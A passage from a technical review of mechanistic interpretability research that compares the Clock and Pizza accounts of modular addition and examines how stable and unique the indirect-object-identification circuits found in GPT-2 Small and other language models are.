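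They then trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. The boundary was not strict, and some networks probably used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. One very wide network with ordinary attention, which took several tries to find, counted as a Pizza on both metrics. Another had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded, so the label can depend on the checkpoint.

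The comparison also leaves out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings circular enough to be included. The researchers did not work out how the rest solved it.

### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step mainly by running their networks on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how the MLP layer does it in networks with constant attention. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with a phase φ that sets where on the circle it responds most. Its output weights have the same frequency and twice the phase. Because the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

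∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c).

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the main network, the rectangles' total area differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The upper bounds on this error from a compact proof were much looser, at 48% to 70%. The researchers trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Across those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

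The Clock formula nevertheless fitted the main network's logits as a whole better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variation against 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. Up to a constant, this wave adds −cos w(a−b) × cos w(a+b−c) to the score. For 0 + 29 at frequency 1, −cos w(a−b) is 0.999, so the wave adds most where the Pizza signal disappears. When a = b, this factor is −1, so the wave weakens a signal that is already strong. Together, these effects make the score depend less on a − b.

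Zhong and colleagues had already found extra circles in their Pizza network that follow the same formula, though removing them lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Constant attention rules out the Clock's multiplication in the attention layer, yet Yip and colleagues' network had Clock-like logits. The form of the logits is therefore weak evidence about the steps that produced them.

The factor still has some influence even in an ideal network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that add the two embeddings and have neurons for every frequency, with evenly spread phases. It proves that, when the neurons square their input, the right answer, a + b, gets the highest score, but there are also false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 0 + 29, the false peaks are at 0 and 58.

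### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a single description for Clocks and Pizzas. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders for several divisors determine a number if the divisors have no common factors. For example, let n = 91, which is 7 × 13. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, those with remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, like the classes in the coset account of group multiplication.

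A prime such as 59 has no useful cosets, so the team introduced approximate cosets, runs of numbers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. For 0 + 29, the frequency-1 circle might narrow the answer down to 28, 29 and 30, and the frequency-2 circle to 58, 29 and 0. Only 29 is in both sets. Real neurons respond to longer runs, most strongly to the numbers in the middle, and the network adds up their outputs.

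The team also proved how many frequencies are enough. With m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, five frequencies give a lead of more than 0.5 with at least 90% probability. The required number grows only logarithmically with n, and the number in trained networks grew roughly the same way. The proof uses the Clock's score, which lacks the Pizza's extra factor.

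McCracken and colleagues tested the description on networks with one to four layers. In most training settings, the networks kept perfect accuracy when fitted waves replaced the neurons' inputs. With n = 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce those cosets.

This account reconciles the Clock and the Pizza by leaving out the step on which they differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could carry it out. Because a pure Clock and a pure Pizza would both fit the account, it can't show whether trained networks contain both.

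### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that overlaps with McCracken's, made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also match in what reaches the MLP layer. At a single frequency, each pair (a, b) corresponds to two angles, and a network can pass these to the MLP layer in several ways.

- It can keep both circle positions, as four numbers. The pairs then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.
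- It can add the two positions, as the Pizza does. The pairs then fill a disc, and a pair's distance from the centre depends on a − b.
- It can add the two angles, as the Clock does. The pairs then form a circle, on which all 59 pairs with the same answer share one point and a − b is lost.

The team proved a theorem about neurons whose input is cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), a wave in a plus a wave in b. If φ₁ equals φ₂ in every neuron, the inputs form a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs form a torus. The Clock's circle cannot occur, and the team concludes that it "does not occur naturally in practice".

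The theorem supports this conclusion only if real neurons receive just sums of a-values and b-values, as it assumes. A Clock needs cos w(a+b), which involves products of those values, so the assumption itself rules out the Clock.

To check, the team downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and applied principal component analysis to the neurons of one frequency in each. This method finds the directions in which data vary most, called principal components. In both networks, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. The evidence is the disc shape, since a Clock would produce a circle, which is also two-dimensional and would give an equally high percentage. For comparison, in a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, and the points formed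 a torus.

The researchers also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b, and most neurons in both attention designs peaked at or near such pairs. The distributions of peak pairs differed by 0.03 between the two attention designs, on a measure where 0 means identical, and by 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and the side-by-side network.

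A disc at the MLP layer's input is good evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, in which attention multiplies the inputs before that layer. It is much weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' original account. They assigned the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together and read the summed angle from the MLP layer's output, so a disc at its input is compatible with their account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found circles in later layers of deeper networks.

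### What still differs

Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also receive a product term that depends on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention performing a small part of the multiplication, too weakly to produce the Clock's circle. Gradient symmetricity still separates the two attention designs fairly well. On the same kind of distance measure, they were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, which the team labels a very strong difference, and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance. Neither metric classified every network correctly.

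A network can have both a nearly perfect disc and asymmetric gradients. The disc describes only the 59 × 59 pairs that the network receives, while gradients also measure its response to embedding vectors that don't correspond to any number. Two networks can give the same output for every pair and still respond differently to a small change in an embedding.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and count the torus as the same kind of solution, because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. This relationship holds for any neurons that add a wave in a to a wave in b at the same frequency. It shows that the networks share this additive form, but grouping them together obscures a difference in how much information about a − b they keep.

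For one-layer networks with circular embeddings, the evidence favours one main algorithm, close to the Pizza, with attention contributing varying amounts of multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' own experiments found hybrids and gradual transitions, which fit this reading. Whether the networks with the most multiplication deserve a separate name depends partly on how much detail "algorithm" should cover.

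Neither of the earlier teams appears to have published a reply. The closest is a paper by Yip and colleagues, which shares a co-author, Lawrence Chan, with the original Clock study, but it predates both papers that argue for a single algorithm. Later work has not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) presents the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions but also cites the Chinese Remainder account as unifying them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as a Clock, and Barez and colleagues still give trigonometric identities as the learned algorithm.

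## Indirect object identification: one model, one task, many circuits

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit for it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and IOI has since become a standard test case for circuit research. Researchers who study IOI in GPT-2 Small all use the same weights, yet they report different circuits, and different scores for the same circuit, so the differences must come from the prompts and the methods.

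### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how much higher the model's logit was for the right name (Mary) than for the subject (John). The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, and sorted those heads into seven classes.

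| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record, at the second "John", to locate the first |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend directly from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from the subject, John |
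| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the right name if researchers ablate the name movers |

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends directly to another. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Three heads in the late layers had the largest positive effect on the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched what the four S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, the name movers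 attended more to "John".

Path patching also showed that the induction and duplicate token heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, and little about which name it is. Altering the apparent position of the first "John" in these heads' output lowered the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

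When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, took over the copying. A circuit can therefore leave out components that the model would use under slightly different conditions.

The full circuit had a faithfulness of 87%, but a smaller one without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so faithfulness alone could not establish which was the better account. The researchers therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform equally well after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. Some of these sets produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's full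 logit difference. The researchers also left all the MLP layers running throughout, although the model could not do the task without them.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues got the 87% by replacing the output of heads outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, and by also ablating the circuit's own heads at tokens where the circuit does not use them. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit in other ways. Scores rose substantially when they ablated edges, the connections between components, instead of whole heads. Scores fell when the replacement values came from a single three-name sentence, and again when the ablation ignored token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred "John".

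The version closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, with specific edges at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model. Scores also rose with the number of sentences in the average, and were higher for prompts beginning with "John and Mary" than for those beginning with "Mary and John".

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower figure on the real data.

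Scores for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took this to mean that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) attribute the extreme scores mostly to the metric. In GPT-2 Small and a small Pythia model, the worst percentages came from prompts where the full model's preference between the two names was close to zero, because the calculation divides by that preference. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

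They also found a real difference behind the pattern. When the model's preference is weak, its most important edges contribute much less than usual while the minor ones change little, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. They advise averaging before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. Dividing first explains the scores in the thousands, but it is less clear that it explains the spread in the middle half.

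None of this shows which measurement is right, and Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single answer. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which do not vary between inputs. The edge counts as part of the circuit if it is ablated by setting it to zero, because that breaks the program, but not if it is given its value from another input, because that value is the same. When the researchers used the same ablation to find the circuit as to define the correct one, all three automatic methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

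For IOI, they suggest using zero ablation to study what makes the model output a name at all, and average ablation to study what makes it output one of the two names rather than the other.

### Resampling and rewording the prompts

Automatic methods such as EAP-IG score every edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026; first released October 2025) point out that such a circuit is an estimate from a sample and should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They first measured each edge's effect in GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the effect's average size. With EAP's faster estimates, it was often larger than the average.

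They then tested how much this affects the finished circuit. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of IOI circuits.

| Change to the data | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts | 0.67 | 0.39 |
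| Generate new prompts | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The GPT-2 Small circuits in this study had about 20 edges each, and two with an overlap of 0.67 share 16 of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit needs an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable. Neither model reaches this. Resampling old prompts lowers the overlap more than writing new ones does, probably because sampling with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so each new dataset contains less information.

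Changing the method had a larger effect. EAP-IG can average slopes along a path between two inputs or between two sets of internal activations. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the input version found a 20-edge circuit and the activation version found a 5-edge circuit, with only one edge in common. The 20-edge circuit disagreed with the full model's predictions on 11% of prompts and the 5-edge circuit on 10%, so neither is clearly better on this test. Méloux and colleagues note that non-identifiability would produce such results, but that the results do not prove it, since a better estimator might remove some of the instability.

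Wu, Tonin and Cevher built an estimator for that purpose. EAP-IG uses an average slope, which treats each activation as if it changed at a constant rate. If an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 as the input moves in three equal steps, and the metric's slope with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1 during those steps, its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11, so it would rank this activation above one whose contribution is 1.

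The new method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that occurs in the same step, which gives the correct 0.67. In tests on four models and three tasks, including IOI, CEAP circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Part of the resampling problem therefore comes from a flaw in the estimator, and better methods can reduce that part.

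The team reached a different conclusion about rewording when they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Circuits were similar within a template but could differ greatly between templates. This was clearest in another task, subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 Small's templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. IOI circuits also varied by template. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method without patching. Their IOI circuits clustered by prompt structure, and heads in different clusters received different signals for identifying the right name.

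This result can probably be reconciled with the overlap of 0.89 that Méloux and colleagues measured after paraphrasing. They averaged edge scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit, and an average over many templates can stay almost the same even if each template uses its own edges. If that happened here, the stable circuit summarizes several mechanisms and may not describe what the model does on any particular prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of templates is unlimited.

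### Crossing seven analytic choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied what happens when all these choices vary together. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. A circuit would be useful documentation only if a second competent analyst would report something compatible.

Mahale listed options for seven choices: the objective used to find the circuit, the ablation, the source of corrupted inputs, the metric, the threshold for keeping edges, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed used to sample prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. The grid had 18,480 specifications, each with one option for every choice. One of the seven objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these,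 no circuit met the threshold, so the results cover the remaining 7,561.

The circuits had little in common. The median pair shared 4% of its edges, and only 1% of pairs had an overlap above 0.8. The median overlap is still far above chance, since two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would share about 0.3%.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. It recorded whether most of the circuit lay in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Nine different statements resulted, and these were the most common:

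| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |

Two specifications chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time, against a possible maximum of about 89% for nine statements. Mahale's loosest standard for filing a statement required support from 80% of specifications, and the most common statement had about half that. A simple vote among the specifications would therefore select a statement that most of them contradict.

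The two most common statements place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model, but they also describe circuits of very different sizes. The threshold rule mostly produced extreme sizes, with 2,492 specifications giving circuits of 10 edges and 2,067 giving circuits of 10,000. All the 10,000-edge circuits led to the same statement. It must have been the early, distributed one, because no other statement about distributed circuits was common enough to account for them all. Much of the contradiction is therefore probably between very small and very large circuits. The 2022 circuit runs from early heads that detect the repeated name to late heads that copy the other name, so a rule that names only the dominant layers could label it early or late, depending on the cutoff.

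Mahale's controls support this reading.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All usable specifications | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size omitted from the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and size omitted from the statement | 27.1% |
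| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Of the analyst's choices, holding the metric fixed reduced disagreement the most, but most pairs still disagreed. Holding the sample of prompts fixed made almost no difference. Comparing only circuits of the same size had the largest effect overall, reducing disagreement to about 27%, although the analyst doesn't set size directly because it results from the analysis.

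At equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often on average than random ones, which is evidence that they contain real information about the model. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more lower the 27% average because they never disagreed with others of their size. Among circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, the disagreement at any one size ranged from 34% to 58%. The advantage over random circuits held only up to 200 edges. Above 1,000 edges, a random circuit touches every head and MLP layer in the model, so all random circuits produce the same statement.

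The 73.2% figure depends on this grid, which gives equal weight to every combination of choices, including many that few analysts would make. The analysis kept almost every specification that used comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage from removing the circuit, but discarded 78% of those that used sufficiency, which is based on how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the usable results instead of the planned 25%.

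The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version of the experiment for Pythia-160m but had not run it when the August 2026 paper came out. Whether circuits that share so few edges could still be doing the same thing is a separate question.

### The model's mistakes

A circuit can also be tested on prompts the model gets wrong. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on only 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated, so a circuit can fail to reproduce these errors and still have an excellent average score. With average ablation, the 2022 circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors, giving the right answer on the rest. Replacement values from single sentences raised the match on errors to 40.6% but lowered the match on correct choices to 91.2%.

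Errors are rare in the data used to find circuits, so automatic methods might have too few to work with. The researchers tested this by giving errors half the total weight during discovery. The circuits' average match on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while their match on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The shortage of errors therefore explains only part of the problem.

They then looked for what the 2022 circuit had left out. A search added attention heads at particular tokens, with a reward for each additional model error reproduced and penalties for lost correct answers and for circuit size. The final circuit had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2% for the original. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

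Two controls tested whether adding random heads, or making any change that favoured "John", would have a similar effect. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The original circuit reproduced 20% when its output was shifted towards the subject's name until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit. The chosen heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

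Zhang and colleagues traced part of that information to the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", for example, some of the restored heads pass information about "bone" to the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the subject. When they replaced this information with its equivalent for "snack", the circuit gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. A second route runs through heads in the first layer, which change the representation that the name movers use to find the right name. Restoring this route's effect on the name movers alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

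The three-step procedure described in 2022 does not involve the object, so it cannot explain these mistakes. The new findings are more consistent with the earlier classes of heads, because the restored heads act through the S-inhibition and name mover heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. For this circuit, the findings add to the earlier account more than they contradict it, though a quarter of the model's errors remain unexplained.

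## Whether different circuits are the same mechanism

Two circuits for the same task that share few edges could be different samples of one mechanism, redundant mechanisms in the same model, or a correct account and a mistaken one. Overlap alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but each predicts different results in other experiments.

| Relation between the circuits | What experiments should find |
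|---|---|
| One mechanism, sampled twice | Repeating the same search also gives different circuits, and each circuit works on the other's inputs |
| Redundant mechanisms | Removing either circuit from the model does little harm, but removing both destroys the behaviour |
| One right, one wrong | The wrong circuit fails a stricter test, for example by ignoring changes in the input that should matter |

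Sometimes no available test decides between two explanations, which is the problem of non-identifiability.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

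Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies. In one, "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's output and then work out what its neurons compute. The team ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, which had to fit both the neuron's activity and the labels of the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

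A single neuron can be labelled as computing two different functions. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if every output above 0.3 counts as a 1, and AND if only outputs above 0.7 do. Both labels are valid as long as the later neurons can be labelled to match.

In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could carry it out. To test a match, they change one intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates. They tried two algorithms on the example network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

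As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

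These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves a lot of freedom in labelling the neurons. Still, the results show that an explanation can score perfectly on the standard tests without being unique. Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

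### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia language models for circuits that perform the same copying task, in which the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control set. Three searches per set in each model gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference to the output.

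Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts and little from word frequency.

The edges that differed were also useful for every band. In the largest model, the edges common to all five sets recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding one band's own edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band's prompts and by 73 points on the other bands' prompts. The same number of random edges added 1 point. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy.

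Circuits from rarer words transferred better to common words than common-word circuits did to rarer words. In the largest model, the rarer-word circuits reached 92% accuracy on common words, while the common-word circuits reached 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation, because the rarer-word circuits there were not consistently larger and did not transfer better.

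The researchers also copied internal activity from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because late in the network the activity at the last word may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

A control experiment showed that the tests can detect real differences. The team trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorised answer when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

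Differences of this kind may also occur in pretrained models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports how well IOI circuits found on one kind of prompt work on another. In one comparison, a circuit from ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.62 on a variant with letters. The circuit from the letter variant scored 0.90 on its own and 0.65 on the ordinary ones. A drop in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms than a drop in one, which can occur because one circuit contains most of the other.

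### Agreement beyond chance

Two circuits with the same overall accuracy may still fail on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in their four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Mahale applied the same measure to the IOI circuits from the grid of analytic choices and found 60% agreement. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable, mainly because of a second statistic, Cohen's kappa.

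Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two circuits each get 90 of 100 prompts right. If their errors are unrelated, both should be right on about 81 prompts and both wrong on about 1, so they would agree on about 82 by chance.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
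| Unrelated errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Six errors in common | 86 | 8 | 6 | 92% | 0.56 |
| All errors in common | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 1 |

Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Among circuits of equal size, agreement rose from 52% to 92% as accuracy rose from 51% to 95%. Kappa never exceeded 0.047, so the circuits agreed more often only because they were right more often.

The same correction changes how to interpret the figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues. Their circuits for the four larger models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. At those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples. The observed agreement of 78% to 93% is therefore no evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples. Circuits from different bands agreed 1 to 3 points more often than circuits from the same band, a more useful finding because it suggests that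 word frequency did not affect which examples they got wrong.

The two studies tested different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that changing the inputs leads to circuits with different functions. Mahale also varied the method, ablation and metric, and found that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. Changing the method can produce a worse circuit. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% or more for ACDC.

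Mahale's low kappa also doesn't prove that GPT-2 Small has several mechanisms for IOI. Circuits with 51% accuracy on a choice between two names are close to chance, so we can't learn much from them about how the model does the task. The 95% accurate circuits are more informative, but the full model gets fewer than 1% of such prompts wrong, so most of these circuits' errors must come from what they leave out or from the ablation. Two circuits that each capture only part of the same mechanism could leave out different parts and so fail on different prompts.

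### Redundancy inside one model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with little in common. Their method learns which edges to keep and penalises edges that earlier circuits used. For IOI in GPT-2, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, the method found pairs of circuits with over 90% accuracy and overlaps of 5% to 11%.

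Their explanation is that a transformer adds up many small contributions. Suppose ten edges each add 1 point to the right answer's score, and the model needs 4 points to choose it. Any four of the edges are enough, so there are 210 possible four-edge circuits, some with no edges in common. Chen and colleagues prove that many different circuits of this kind exist in large models if contributions add up roughly linearly. But in the ten-edge example the intact model uses all ten edges at once, so each of the 210 circuits is part of one sum rather than a separate mechanism.

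Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because the circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Running a circuit alone can't show this, since doing so removes most of the model. The two IOI circuits also don't behave like independent alternatives. Removing the smaller one from the model leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

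A small shared core could explain this. Across 20 searches, the IOI circuits shared only 11 edges, but those 11 were over 90% accurate on their own, and three of them reached 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three, their method could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task, though it could still find one for each of the two name orders separately. Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, so it doesn't reflect how much more these few edges matter than the rest.

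Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, studied backup redundancy, which they illustrate with two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle still breaks unless Billy's rock is also stopped.

In GPT-2, corrupting the name mover heads for IOI had an effect of 1.16, compared with 0.60 for their backups, when various later components were held at their original values so that they could not compensate. In an earlier test without this control, the effects were 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which would suggest that the backups matter more.

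Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether individual neurons are redundant in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The test used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question about the intermediate step, such as who the main character is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activity of random neurons never did.

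Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the model's answer ranged from one neuron to eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative.

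The adding-up explanation predicts this pattern. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and a weak preference takes less to overturn, so more subsets of neurons can overturn it. Whether a circuit looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model is to giving another answer.

### Accurate circuits that explain the wrong thing

In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that a smaller model relied on when answering questions about capital cities, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Setting these chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. This seems convincing but could mislead, because the answer barely changed when Yavuz gave the neurons their values from questions about other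 capitals. Their activity was nearly constant across questions.

The three-edge IOI circuit may be similar. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. None of its edges feeds the part of the head that determines where it attends, so when everything else is zero the head presumably attends to all words equally. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The subject's name occurs twice, so the circuit probably lowers its logit twice as much as the other name's, leaving the other name ahead. In the intact model, the same head mostly attends to the correct name and lowers its logit. If this reading is correct, the circuit gets the right answer in a way the model normally doesn't.

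### Overlap depends on what is being counted

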